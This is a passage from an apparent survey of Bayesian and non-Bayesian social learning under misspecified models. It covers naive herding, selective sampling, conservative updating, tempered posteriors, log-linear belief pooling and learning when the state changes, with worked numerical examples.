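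Bohren and Hauser's model differs from Frick and colleagues' in several ways at once. Frick and colleagues report results for other combinations of assumptions, which help separate the effects of these differences.

| How agents see others' choices | Possible states | Do some agents always act on private signals alone? | Is a small enough error harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random private meetings | A continuous range | No | No |
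| Random private meetings | A short list | No | Yes |
| Public record | A short list | No | No |
| Public record | Two | Yes | Yes |

A short list of states is therefore not enough when choices are public. Once agents who share a public record are nearly certain of the state, their choices depend on their tastes and the common belief, and hardly at all on their private signals. The pattern of choices is then almost the same in either state, so a slight misreading can decide which way beliefs drift. The independent agents prevent this, though they protect only weakly when their share is very small. *Consensus and Disagreement* (2023) compares them to agents in averaging models who keep some weight on their own first opinion.

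The two papers are consistent. Together they indicate that a Bayesian group can tolerate small errors if its members' observations keep depending on the true state, either directly or through people who form their own views. The group is at risk when its members eventually learn only from one another's conclusions.

### Mistaking followers for independent witnesses

Some large errors about other people are easy to make. In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) study people who act in sequence and treat each earlier choice as if it reflected only that person's private signal, neglecting that earlier people were also learning from those before them. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) give the example of a consumer who thinks every buyer of a popular new product had independent evidence that it was good.

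Suppose 100 diners in a row choose restaurant A. In the simplest model, where everyone's signal is equally strong, a diner who understands herding infers at most two signals in favour of A, because everyone after the first few was following the crowd. Eyster and Rabin's naive diner counts each choice as a separate signal and so infers 100.

This mistake has a large effect even if each person's choice reveals their exact belief. The second person correctly combines two signals. The third adds the log-odds from the first two people's beliefs and a new signal, and so counts the first signal twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the number doubles with each later person, so the tenth counts it 256 times.

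The weight on the first signal always equals the combined weight on all the others. If every signal is right 70% of the time, the later signals can at best cancel the first, and only if they all point the other way. Once one later signal agrees with the first, beliefs move towards certainty in that direction. A long line of naive people therefore becomes certain of the wrong answer 30% of the time. Someone who counted every signal once would almost never be wrong after 100 signals.

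In Eyster and Rabin's main example, signals vary in strength and a few are nearly conclusive. Their naive agents became fully confident of the wrong state in 11% of simulations, although rational agents in the same setting always learn the truth. A group of rational agents can also settle on a wrong answer in some settings, but if its members have the right model and are 99% sure, they are right 99% of the time.

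Naive agents may even learn less well in a group than alone. Eyster and Rabin consider three people who take turns forever, each receiving a new private signal every turn. Any of them would eventually learn the truth alone, but when they watch one another, they can all become certain of something false, because they keep misreading one another's choices even as they receive good evidence.

Eyster and Rabin's result shows that fresh private evidence does not protect a group against every error in its model. This is consistent with Bohren and Hauser's theorem, which covers only small errors. In Bohren and Hauser's framework, agents still learn the truth if they only slightly overestimate how many of their predecessors acted independently. Eyster and Rabin's agents make a larger error, because they assume that all their predecessors acted independently when only the first did.

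### Whose choices come to light?

People can also be wrong about which choices they get to see. For example, a website might show purchases more often than decisions not to buy. Frick and colleagues note that if one choice is more noticeable than the other and people slightly underestimate the difference, beliefs can drift to an extreme, even if everyone is right about tastes.

Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, studies this kind of selection in a model where agents act in sequence and private signals are occasionally very strong. Zhao proves that agents who understand the selection and correct for it choose correctly with a probability that approaches one. For example, suppose a site displays 90% of purchases and 30% of refusals, and a customer sees 90 purchases and 30 refusals. Dividing each count by its display rate gives an estimate of 100 of each. If the site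 instead displays every purchase and no refusals, the customer can infer a refusal from each missing record.

Arbitrarily small errors about the display rule can prevent this. Suppose the site displays 99% of purchases and no refusals, but customers believe that it displays every purchase. When the previous customer's purchase is missing from the record, the next customer concludes that they refused. They would have refused only if, after weighing all the evidence, they thought the product at least as likely to be bad as good. The next customer therefore refuses too, unless their own signal favours the product. However long the history, one purchase in a hundred still goes missing, so customers keep making mistakes.

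This failure may be much milder than the one Frick and colleagues describe. If the product is good and private signals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a signal points the wrong way 25% of the time. Zhao's argument then gives a lower bound of 0.25% on the error rate, and this bound shrinks in proportion to the share of missing records. The true error rate could be higher.

The example also relies on customers being completely certain that the site never omits a purchase. A customer who allowed for occasional omissions would treat a missing record as strong evidence of a refusal, but not as proof. Zhao proves only that no single margin of error is safe for all display rules. For any given rule, small enough errors may still be harmless.

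### When a small error helps

Agents who slightly underrate other people's information break a wrong consensus sooner, so they can learn better than agents with the right model. In *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024) determine how large this mistake can be before it becomes harmful.

The exponent α again measures how rare very strong signals are, and α̂ is the exponent that agents believe applies to everyone else. Agents are condescending if α̂ is greater than α. After n identical choices, the next agent departs from the consensus only if its private signal puts the probability that the consensus is right below about n^(−1/α̂). The chance of such a signal is about n^(−α/α̂) if the consensus is wrong and about n^(−(α+1)/α̂) if it is right, because strong signals against a correct choice are rarer.

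If these probabilities shrink faster than 1/n, their sum over all n is finite, and there is some chance that nobody ever breaks the consensus. Otherwise the sum is infinite, and someone eventually breaks the consensus. The table gives three cases where the true exponent is 1.

| Exponent agents believe others have | Chance of breaking a wrong consensus | Chance of breaking a right consensus | Result |
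|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | n^(−1.25) | n^(−2.5) | A wrong consensus can last forever |
| 1.5 | n^(−0.67) | n^(−1.33) | Only a right consensus can last |
| 2.5 | n^(−0.4) | n^(−0.8) | No consensus lasts |

Arieli and colleagues prove that when α̂ differs from α, the expected number of mistakes agents make is finite if and only if α̂ exceeds α by less than one. Even very slight condescension is therefore enough to keep that number finite.

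The direction of the error is crucial. If agents overrate others' information even slightly, a wrong consensus has some chance of lasting forever. But by the same approximation, this chance falls very quickly as the overestimate shrinks, so a tiny overestimate does much less harm than a tiny misjudgment of tastes can do.

Condescension helps later agents, who can learn more from choices that reflect private signals, but each agent who practises it would choose better, on average, by giving earlier choices their proper weight. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) reports a conjecture that the same mistake also improves learning among agents who observe one another repeatedly, as in the model of Harel and colleagues, but nobody seems to have proved it yet.

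## Can cautious updating beat Bayes' rule when the model is wrong?

Each member of a group needs a rule for its own evidence, whatever it does with its neighbours' beliefs. In the averaging models, that rule is usually Bayes' rule. A more cautious agent might move only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior. If its belief after n observations is q_n, and Bayes' rule would take it to B(q_n, x) on seeing x, it moves instead to

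q_(n+1) = (1 − γ) × q_n + γ × B(q_n, x),

where the weight γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. Phillips and Edwards introduced this rule, known as conservative updating, in psychology in 1966, and economists have since used it to describe people who react too little to new evidence.

Bervoets and colleagues, in a working paper last revised in October 2025, show that this apparent bias can produce better forecasts than Bayes' rule when all of an agent's candidate models are wrong. By Berk's theorem, a Bayesian settles on the single candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. A conservative agent whose weight γ shrinks at a suitable rate instead settles on the best mixture of candidates, which is an average of their forecasts weighted by the agent's belief in each.

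In the earlier example of a fair coin with candidates 0.3 and 0.6, a Bayesian becomes certain of 0.6. The conservative agent ends up with two thirds of its belief on 0.6 and one third on 0.3, so its forecast is 0.5, which is correct.

### Why the agent keeps some doubt

Suppose the agent is almost certain of 0.6 and has only a tiny belief in 0.3. Under Bayes' rule, a head multiplies that tiny belief by 0.5 and a tail multiplies it by 1.75. One of each multiplies it by 0.875, so the belief fades.

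If the agent moves only a tenth of the way to the Bayesian posterior each time, the multipliers are 0.95 and 1.075. One of each multiplies the belief by about 1.02, so it grows, as it does for any weight below two thirds. Full Bayesian steps compound, so the belief shrinks because the product of their two multipliers is below one. The effects of small steps nearly add up, so the belief grows because the average of the full Bayesian multipliers is 1.125, which is above one.

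Bervoets and colleagues point out a parallel with an investment problem that J. L. Kelly studied in 1956. Each hypothesis is like an asset whose return is the probability it assigned to what happened. A Bayesian's beliefs then change like the weights in a portfolio that is never rebalanced, which eventually consists almost entirely of the asset that grew fastest. The best mixture corresponds to the portfolio that grows fastest when the investor restores the same weights after every period. A conservative agent with a small γ does something similar, because it returns most of the way to its earlier beliefs after each observation.

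### How the proof works

Bervoets and colleagues begin by splitting each step into an average part and a random part:

q_(n+1) − q_n = γ_(n+1) × [H(q_n) + U_(n+1)].

H(q_n) is the gap between the agent's belief and the posterior it would reach on average under the true data distribution. U_(n+1) is the noise from the particular observation, which averages zero. Recursions of this form are called stochastic approximation, which Robbins and Monro introduced in 1951.

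As the steps shrink, the luck cancels out over many of them, and the agent's belief comes to follow the smooth curve dq/dt = H(q). For a single hypothesis θ,

H_θ(q) = q_θ × [Σ p(x) × p_θ(x) / p_q(x) − 1],

where p(x) is the true probability of x, p_θ(x) is the probability under θ, and p_q(x) is the agent's own forecast. A hypothesis gains belief if the ratio of its probability to the agent's forecast averages more than one.

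Forecasts improve along this curve. The average log score, Σ p(x) log p_q(x), rises whenever the belief is moving, and a higher score means a smaller KL divergence from the truth. The belief therefore cannot return to a value it has left.

An agent that starts with some belief in every hypothesis cannot settle anywhere other than the best mixture, although other resting points exist. Certainty about any one hypothesis is a resting point, because Bayes' rule cannot revive a hypothesis with zero probability. But at every resting point other than the best mixture, at least one hypothesis with zero probability would gain if the agent gave it any belief at all, as 0.3 does in the coin example. The agent never completely loses its belief in that hypothesis, so it cannot settle there. This was the hardest part to prove, because the resting points can form continuous lines.

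The weights must satisfy two conditions. Their sum must be infinite, or the agent will stop learning too soon. With weights of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent's belief in a hypothesis can never fall below half its initial value. The sum of e^(−c/γ_n) must also be finite for every positive c, so the weights must shrink faster than 1/log n. Weights of 1/n, 1/√n and 1/(log n)² all meet both conditions. The agent can use a noisy estimate of the posterior in each step if the errors average zero, which helps when the exact posterior is too hard to calculate.

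Statisticians already knew the same procedure as predictive recursion. In *Convergence rate for predictive recursion estimation of finite mixtures*, Martin (2011) had already proved that it converges to the best mixture of a finite list of candidates when all of them are wrong. That proof treats the best mixture as the only resting point, so Bervoets and colleagues add to it by studying other resting points. They also allow weights that shrink more slowly. *Stochastic Approximation Algorithm for Estimating Mixing Distribution for Dependent Observations* (2020) extends the procedure to observations that depend on one another.

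### Forecasting the signal or identifying the state?

An agent can forecast its signals perfectly without knowing which state is true. Bervoets and colleagues illustrate this with two states and two signals, h and ℓ. In the true state, h appears two thirds of the time. The agent thinks h has some probability a in the true state and 1 − a in the other.

If a is 10%, the agent has the meaning of the signal backwards. It takes each h as strong evidence for the wrong state, and a Bayesian becomes certain of that state. The conservative agent keeps a belief of 7/24 in the true state, because this makes its forecast of h correct:

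7/24 × 0.1 + 17/24 × 0.9 = 2/3.

If a is 90%, the agent is right about the signal's direction but overestimates its strength. A Bayesian learns the true state, and the conservative agent stops at a belief of 17/24, again because that belief makes the forecast correct. In both cases the Bayesian forecasts h with a probability of 90% forever, while the conservative agent forecasts it with the correct probability of 67%.

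The table adds some milder errors, to which the same theorem applies.

| Assumed chance of h in the true state | Bayesian's final belief in the true state | Conservative agent's final belief in the true state |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 29% |
| 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 67% (correct) | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 100% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% | 71% |

Conservative updating gives no protection in the second row, where the agent reads the signal backwards but has its strength right, so the wrong state predicts the data perfectly. The agent keeps some doubt only when a mixture predicts better than any single hypothesis. The last two rows show the opposite problem. The agent has good evidence for the true state but does not become certain, because it is trying to match the frequency of h.

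Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the agent's goal. If the agent must bet on the more likely state, both rules lead to the same choice in every row. If it wants to minimise the squared error of its belief, and the only possible cases are those in the first and last rows, conservative updating is better when the chance of a reversed signal is above about 15%. Under a logarithmic score, which penalises certainty in a falsehood without limit, conservative updating is better if there is any chance of reversal.

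Bervoets and colleagues also describe an agent who studies diet, sleep and health and wrongly assumes that diet and sleep are independent. Mixtures of independent distributions can produce any correlation, so with a varied enough list of models, a conservative agent learns to forecast all three correctly. But every model on its list still implies that diet has no effect on sleep, so the agent would wrongly expect a change of diet to leave sleep unchanged. Bervoets and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that the agent has found the correct causal model.

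### The price when the model is right

Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2009), in *Non-Bayesian Learning*, had already studied the same rule for agents whose list includes the truth. They proved that an agent who always underreacts eventually forecasts accurately, with probability one. The logarithm of its belief in the truth rises on average at every step and can never exceed zero, so it must converge. An agent who overreacts may become certain of something false. In one of their examples, an agent who moves more than twice as far as Bayes' rule requires does so at least half the time.

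The agent must choose its weight before it sees the next observation. Epstein and colleagues describe someone who tosses a fair coin and wonders whether it favours tails. This person applies Bayes' rule in full after a tail but moves only part of the way to the Bayesian belief after a head. If the alternative to a fair coin is a 40% chance of heads, and the person moves less than 80% of the way after each head, they become certain of the alternative at least half the time.

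These theorems don't cover how long learning takes, and it can be extremely slow with shrinking weights. Suppose signals are right two thirds of the time, and the agent knows this. After 100 signals, a typical Bayesian gives the false state a probability of about one in ten billion. A conservative agent that starts from even chances and uses weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on still gives the false state roughly 25% after 1,000 signals and 15% after a million, according to the smooth-curve approximation. With weights that shrink only as 1/√n, the probability is down to a few percent after 1,000 signals.

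This is because the pull towards the truth weakens as the agent approaches it. Once the agent is nearly certain, a correct signal halves the Bayesian's belief in the false state and a misleading one doubles it. Correct signals are twice as common, so the average multiplier is one, and an agent that takes small steps gains almost nothing on average. Martin proved that the agent's beliefs can approach the best mixture at nearly the rate 1/√n, but only if that mixture includes every candidate. When the model is correct, the best mixture is a single candidate, so this condition fails.

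Bervoets and colleagues note that if a conservative agent's belief never settles on one hypothesis, its model must be wrong. They suggest that lasting doubt could therefore serve as a warning that a Bayesian would not get. But beliefs settle so slowly under this rule that an agent with the right model may also have considerable doubt after a million observations, so the test would need careful calibration.

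### What if the weight stays constant?

An agent with a constant weight still learns the truth if its model is right. If every candidate is wrong, the agent's beliefs may fluctuate forever. Bervoets and colleagues prove that as the constant weight approaches zero, the agent spends nearly all its time close to the best mixture.

With the fair coin and a weight of 10%, the agent's forecast of heads is typically about three percentage points from 50%. With a weight of 1%, it is typically about one point from 50%, but the agent takes ten times as long to recover from a bad starting belief. A weight above two thirds does not help in this example, because the belief in 0.3 then fades as it does for a Bayesian.

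Agents who react more strongly to some observations than to others learn as if those observations were more common than they are. Suppose outcome *a* occurs two thirds of the time, and an agent's two candidate models give it probabilities of 75% and 25%. If the weight the agent puts on each new observation shrinks over time but is always three times as large after *a* as after the other outcome, the agent learns as if *a* occurred six times in seven, and it becomes certain of the 75% model, as a Bayesian would. If the weight is only a third larger after *a*, the agent's forecast settles at 73%, which is closer to the truth than the Bayesian's 75%.

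### Tempering the likelihood

Statisticians more often make Bayes' rule cautious by tempering, which means raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

q_(n+1)(θ) is proportional to q_n(θ) × p_θ(x)^η.

In log-odds, this multiplies the weight of each observation by η. The new belief is a weighted geometric mean of the old belief and the Bayesian posterior, whereas conservative updating takes the arithmetic mean. The log-linear rule and DeGroot's rule differ in the same way.

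Tempering doesn't lead to the best mixture. In the coin example, one head and one tail multiply a tiny belief in 0.3 by 0.875^η, which is below one for every positive η. With η = 0.5, the agent still becomes certain of 0.6, about half as fast as a Bayesian. Bervoets and colleagues argue that whenever one candidate fits best, a tempered agent becomes certain of it, even if the power η changes over time, as long as it doesn't shrink so fast that learning stops.

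McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, explain the difference by what each method minimises. With plenty of data, Bayes' rule and its tempered versions minimise the average of the candidates' separate divergences. For the coin, that average is lowest when all the belief is on 0.6. To find the best mixture, an agent has to minimise the divergence of the averaged forecast, which is zero when two thirds of the belief is on 0.6. McLatchie and colleagues propose a method that does this directly, but it has no simple rule for adding one new observation, whereas a conservative agent needs only its current belief to do so.

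Tempering works well for errors about the strength of evidence. The agent who thinks its signals are right 90% of the time, when they are right only 67% of the time, gives each signal a weight of log 9 instead of log 2. With η = 0.315, it would have the same beliefs as a Bayesian with the correct model, whereas conservative updating leaves it at 71%. But no positive η helps the agent who has reversed the signal's meaning, since that agent would still become certain of the wrong state.

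In practice, the agent does not know how much it exaggerates, so it has to choose η from the data. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen test a method for this, called SafeBayes, in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. For each of several values of η, SafeBayes goes through the data in order and calculates the expected logarithmic loss from predicting the next observation with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current beliefs. It then chooses the η with the smallest total loss.

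In one experiment, the researchers fitted polynomial curves to 100 points. About half the points lay exactly at (0, 0), and the others were random noise around a flat line. The correct curve was flat, but the model's assumption of equal noise everywhere was wrong. Standard Bayesian inference produced a curve that followed the noise and predicted badly. SafeBayes set η to about 0.4 and predicted well. In other experiments, where the model was right, SafeBayes performed almost as well as standard Bayes.

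The standard Bayesian went wrong here by spreading its beliefs over many bad curves, not by becoming certain of one hypothesis too soon. The curves' averaged forecast had a very good logarithmic score, even though their predictions had large squared errors. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore say that standard Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about the logarithmic score. Conservative updating favours mixtures with good logarithmic scores, so it would probably be a poor remedy.

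Tempering improves prediction mostly in small samples. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that once an agent's beliefs have concentrated around the best-fitting hypothesis, the choice of η within any fixed positive range makes almost no difference to its forecasts, whether or not the model is right. This result is compatible with the success of SafeBayes, because the standard Bayesian's beliefs had not concentrated in this way in the polynomial experiment.

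## Do averaging rules keep a group on course when its models are wrong or the world changes?

Conservative updating and tempering change how an agent uses its own evidence, but they don't address what happens when many agents with wrong models pool their beliefs. Every hypothesis the agents consider may be false, and their evidence may favour different hypotheses. Nedić and colleagues prove that agents who follow the log-linear rule still settle on the hypothesis that best fits the whole network's evidence, meaning the one with the smallest sum of KL divergences across all agents.

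### Agreeing on the least bad hypothesis

In their example, two agents receive normally distributed signals with a variance of 1. The mean is 1 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2, but none of the three hypotheses gives the correct mean for either agent. The divergence between two normal distributions with a variance of 1 is half the squared distance between their means.

| Hypothesis | Predicted means for agents 1 and 2 | Agent 1's divergence | Agent 2's divergence | Sum |
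|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0 | 0.125 | 2 | 2.125 |
| B | 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

On its own, agent 1 could not choose between A and B, because they miss its mean by the same distance in opposite directions. Its log-odds would drift randomly, so after 100 signals it would typically favour one of them by several hundred to one, by luck. Agent 2 would have the same problem with B and C, but together the agents settle on B. With equal influence, the log-odds of B against C grow by 0.19 per round on average (half the difference between the two sums), so the agents reach odds of a thousand to one in about 37 rounds.

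The group may settle on a hypothesis that no agent would choose alone. Suppose hypotheses X, Y and Z have divergences of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3 for one agent and 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 for another. Alone, the first agent would become certain of X and the second of Y, but together they become certain of Z. This result depends on the agents having equal influence, which the weights in the theorem guarantee. If the first agent had 80% of the influence, the group would settle on X.

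In the example with the three means, the agents end up certain of 1.5 and 2.5, although both numbers are half a unit too high. By Berk's theorem, a Bayesian who saw both agents' signals and had the same three hypotheses would also become certain of B. The log-linear rule and Bayes' rule are therefore equally robust to this kind of error. The log-linear rule has the advantage that agents need no model of one another, so they can't make the kind of error that misled the Bayesians whom Frick and colleagues studied.

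The result also requires agents to keep receiving private signals. If each agent received only one signal and then averaged forever, the pair would rank C above B about 42% of the time, and further discussion would not correct this. Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2016) state the same condition for Epstein and colleagues' result about agents who underreact in *A Tutorial on Distributed (Non-Bayesian) Learning*. The theorem also requires that no hypothesis rule out a signal that can occur, because under the log-linear rule a probability of zero spreads from one agent to the whole network.

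### Sharing interpretations as well as beliefs

In that theorem, each agent keeps its own way of reading the evidence. People also tell one another what to make of evidence, and Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides study what happens when they do. In their model, an agent's interpretation of a hypothesis is how likely it thinks each signal would be if the hypothesis were true. Agents exchange beliefs over one network and interpretations over another, and the same agent can have a lot of influence in one and little in the other. In each period, an agent takes three steps:

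1. It replaces its interpretation of each hypothesis with a weighted geometric mean of its neighbours' interpretations.
2. It pools its neighbours' beliefs by the log-linear rule.
3. It receives a new private signal and applies Bayes' rule, using the interpretation from the first step.

The first step uses no data, so the agents' interpretations converge to a consensus whatever they observe. This consensus weights each agent's initial interpretation by the agent's influence in the interpretation network. Beliefs then settle on the hypothesis that best fits the group's data under this consensus, with each agent's data weighted by the agent's influence in the belief network.

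In the paper's running example, two communities, each 70% vaccinated, track who becomes severely ill. If the vaccine did nothing, 70% of severe cases would be among vaccinated people, so a lower share means the vaccine works. If the share is 40% in both communities, the vaccine prevents about 71% of severe disease.

Community 1 expects a share of 30% if the vaccine is effective and 70% if it isn't. It judges the vaccine effective whenever the share is below 50%, so it gets the answer right. Community 2 expects 5% if the vaccine is effective and 80% if it isn't. On those expectations, a vaccinated case is 16 times as likely if the vaccine fails, while an unvaccinated case is only about five times as likely if it works. Community 2 therefore judges the vaccine effective only if the share is below about 36%, and it gets the answer wrong.

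The table shows what both communities come to believe when one of them has 90% of the influence in each network.

| Who dominates the belief network | Who dominates the interpretation network | Sharing beliefs only | Sharing interpretations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community 2 | Community 1 | Not effective | Effective |
| Community 1 | Community 2 | Effective | Not effective |

In the first row, sharing interpretations corrects the group because Community 2, which still dominates the belief network, now interprets its data by a more reasonable standard. In the second row, sharing misleads the group because Community 1 adopts a standard by which its own data look like failure. Nobody spreads false data in either case. If the same community dominated both networks, sharing interpretations would not change the outcome.

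Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove a general version of this. A rescue is possible, for some pair of networks, if one agent misreads its own data and another would read them correctly. Corruption is possible if one agent reads its own data correctly and another would misread them.

If every agent starts with a perfect interpretation of its own data under the true hypothesis, sharing interpretations can't help and may do harm. Suppose a vaccine works less well in Community 1, where half of severe cases are among the vaccinated, than in Community 2, where 5% are. Each community's share is exactly what it expects from an effective vaccine. If Community 2 dominates the interpretation network, the consensus standard for an effective vaccine is a share below about 38%. If Community 1 also dominates the belief network, the pooled share is 45.5%, and both communities become certain that the vaccine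 doesn't work. No single standard can fit both sets of data, so the communities would have done better to keep their own standards.

New evidence only makes the group more certain of such a mistake. The speed at which the group reaches a conclusion doesn't show whether it is right, either. In a version of the example where the vaccine works in only one community, the communities settle on "not effective" if they share interpretations and on "effective" if they share only beliefs, and they reach the first conclusion about ten times as fast.

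These results depend on the assumption that agents revise their interpretations only through conversation. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides defend this assumption for cases where agents don't know which hypothesis is true and so can't tell which interpretation the data should correct. But a community that expects either 5% or 80% and sees 40% year after year has good reason to doubt both expectations, which the model doesn't allow.

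### Models learned from limited data

Agents may also know that their models are imprecise. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models*, by Hare, Uribe and colleagues, describes an agent who rolls several labelled dice a limited number of times. The agent then loses access to those dice, receives an unlabelled one, and has to work out which of the labelled dice it matches. The agent knows what each hypothesis predicts only from the labelled rolls.

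The agent first assumes that every possible set of probabilities for a die is equally likely, then updates on the labelled rolls by Bayes' rule. For each hypothesis, it divides the probability of the new rolls given the labelled rolls by the probability they would have without any labelled rolls. The ratio is evidence for the hypothesis if it is above one and against it if it is below one.

With a coin instead of a die, the score of a hypothesis with R labelled tosses approaches (R + 1) times the probability that R tosses of the unlabelled coin would give exactly the recorded number of heads, as tosses of the unlabelled coin accumulate. Suppose the unlabelled coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the share of heads in the agent's records for each labelled coin matches that coin's true rate.

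| Labelled tosses of each coin | Final score of the matching coin (60% heads) | Final score of a wrong coin (30% heads) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 8.2 | about one in 11 million |

The agent accepts a hypothesis if its score is above a threshold, rejects it if the score is below one divided by that threshold, and is otherwise unsure. With a threshold of five, an agent with ten labelled tosses of each coin stays unsure about both forever, while an agent with 100 accepts the right coin and rejects the wrong one. New tosses of the unlabelled coin can't raise the agent's confidence beyond what the labelled tosses support.

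Hare and colleagues have the agent judge each hypothesis separately because comparing scores can mislead when some hypotheses have more data behind them. For example, if the agent had ten labelled tosses of the right coin and 100 of a wrong coin that lands heads 55% of the time, the wrong coin would score 4.8 and the right one 2.8.

When agents share their scores by the log-linear rule with equal influence, everyone ends up with the geometric mean of the individual scores. As the amount of labelled data grows, the scores go to zero for false hypotheses and to infinity for true ones, as in the standard theory. As usual with averaging, though, the shared score is weaker than the agents' combined evidence justifies. If ten agents each had a separate record with six heads in ten tosses, their joint evidence for the matching coin would justify a score of about 26,000, but each agent's score would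 stay at 2.8.

This caution comes from the Bayesian part of the method, in which each agent treats its own model as uncertain. It protects against models that are imprecise because data are scarce. It would not help an agent that was wrong about something else, such as whether the rolls are independent.

### Learning without knowing how others learn

Arieli, Babichenko and Mueller-Frank (2021), in *Sequential Naive Learning*, study agents who know how reliable their own signals are but nothing about anyone else's. Each agent chooses once, in sequence, between A and B, and sees how many earlier agents chose each option but not in what order. The agent takes the share who chose A as its prior probability that A is right and updates it on its own signal by Bayes' rule. It then chooses A with a probability equal to the result, so an agent who is 80% sure of A chooses B one time in five. Psychologists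 call this way of choosing probability matching.

Arieli and colleagues prove that the probability of a correct choice approaches one even if agents' signals differ in quality, as long as that quality doesn't approach zero. If agents take the share as their prior, probability matching is also the only choice rule that works for every kind of informative signal.

The proof treats the record of choices as an urn to which each agent adds a ball. Suppose A is right, signals are 70% accurate, and half the earlier agents chose A. The next agent chooses A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. If 90% had chosen A, the probability would be 90.6%. The probability is always higher than the current share, so the share keeps drifting towards 100%.

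The drift is very slow near the end. Starting from an even split, and ignoring luck in the early choices, the thousandth agent still errs about 19% of the time and the millionth about 11%. Bayesians who all had signals that were right 70% of the time, and followed their own signal when the evidence was balanced, would settle into a wrong herd about 16% of the time. By this estimate, the heuristic does better than that only after several thousand agents. Agents who match probabilities also make worse choices for themselves than if they picked the more likely option, and the benefit goes to those who come later, as with condescension.

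Agents who treat each earlier choice as a separate signal, like Eyster and Rabin's naive diners, do much worse. Arieli and colleagues prove that no way of choosing can fix this, because the agents' priors are too extreme. If 5,100 people chose A and 4,900 chose B, an agent who uses A's share of the choices as a prior gives A a 51% chance, but one who counts each choice as a signal is practically certain of A.

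### When the state changes

All of these methods assume that the state is fixed, so old evidence never loses its value. If the state changes, agents who have become confident in the old state need a lot of new evidence to change their minds. Bordignon, Matta and Sayed (2020), in *Adaptive Social Learning*, simulated ten agents who used the log-linear rule to forecast whether tomorrow would be sunny, cloudy or rainy. The evidence pointed to sun for 200 rounds and then to rain. The agents' beliefs hardly moved until about round 350, when they switched to "cloudy", and they didn't settle on "rainy" until about round 550.

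A lone Bayesian that assumes a fixed state is just as slow to adjust when the state changes. After 200 signals that are 70% accurate, its log-odds are about 68, and it needs about 200 signals from the new state to bring them back to zero.

Bordignon and colleagues propose a rule in which old evidence fades:

log-odds_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × Σ a_ij × log-odds_j(t) + δ × Σ a_ij × (weight of j's new signal).

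The step size δ lies between 0 and 1. The rule multiplies the weight of evidence that is m rounds old by (1 − δ)^m, so with δ = 0.1 evidence loses half its weight in about seven rounds. Agents would make the same choices if they gave new evidence its full weight and shrank only their old log-odds. In that form, the rule is log-linear, with weights that add up to less than one. Molavi and colleagues, who assume a fixed state, treat such weights as a defect because they leave agents in doubt forever, but when the state can change, that doubt allows agents to change their minds.

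The table gives approximate figures for a lone agent with 70% signals.

| Step size δ | Chance of favouring the wrong state, long after the last change | Rounds needed to reverse a settled belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 7 |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 14 |

Bordignon and colleagues prove that as the step size δ shrinks, the chance of error falls exponentially in 1/δ. In this example, the time needed to adjust grows only in proportion to 1/δ, so adjusting a little more slowly makes errors much rarer. Adding agents can also reduce error. If ten agents with independent signals and equal influence average quickly, their chance of error with δ = 0.2 is well below 0.1%, and they react as fast as one agent would.

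Bayesians aren't stubborn if they know that the state can change. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance in each round that the state has switched. It never starts a round more than 99% sure, however strong its past evidence, so it needs only about a dozen signals to change its mind. The problem in the weather example was that both the Bayesian and the log-linear agents assumed a fixed state.

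### Tracking a moving number

*Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2018) compares Bayesian and naive agents when the state is a number that drifts. Each period, the new state equals ρ times the old one, where ρ is at most 1, plus random noise with a variance of 1. Each agent combines a new private signal with its neighbours' estimates from the last period. At best, those estimates reveal the last period's state exactly. An agent that knew that state and had a private signal with a variance of 2 would have an estimate with an error variance of 0.67.

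The Bayesians know how their neighbours form estimates. The naive agents believe that each neighbour's estimate reflects only that neighbour's latest signal. With ρ = 0.9 and a very large group in which everyone sees everyone, the paper's formulas give these error variances for agents whose own signals have a variance of 2:

| Type of agent | Everyone's signals have a variance of 2 | Half the agents' signals have a variance of 5 |
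|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Naive | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Bayesians reach the best possible result only when signals differ in quality. Every estimate mixes new information with older shared information, and averaging over a large group removes the private errors but not the older information. If everyone uses the same mixture, nobody can separate the new information from the old. Suppose instead that agents with good signals put 60% of the weight on their signals and 40% on the older information, while the others do the reverse. A Bayesian can take three times the first group's average and subtract twice the second group's. The older information cancels (3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0), leaving the last period's state.

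Dasaratha and colleagues prove that naive agents always fall short of efficient learning, however large or diverse the group. They prove the same for agents who average their neighbours' estimates in other ways without negative weights. These agents can't subtract the outdated part of those estimates, so worse signals in half the group make their own estimates worse. *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* also studies real networks from 43 Indian villages. When the researchers assigned worse signals to the 8% of people without electricity, Bayesian estimates improved for the typical person with electricity in the vast majority of villages. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State*, a later version of the paper, adds that these failures can occur even in networks where agents would be certain to learn a fixed state efficiently.

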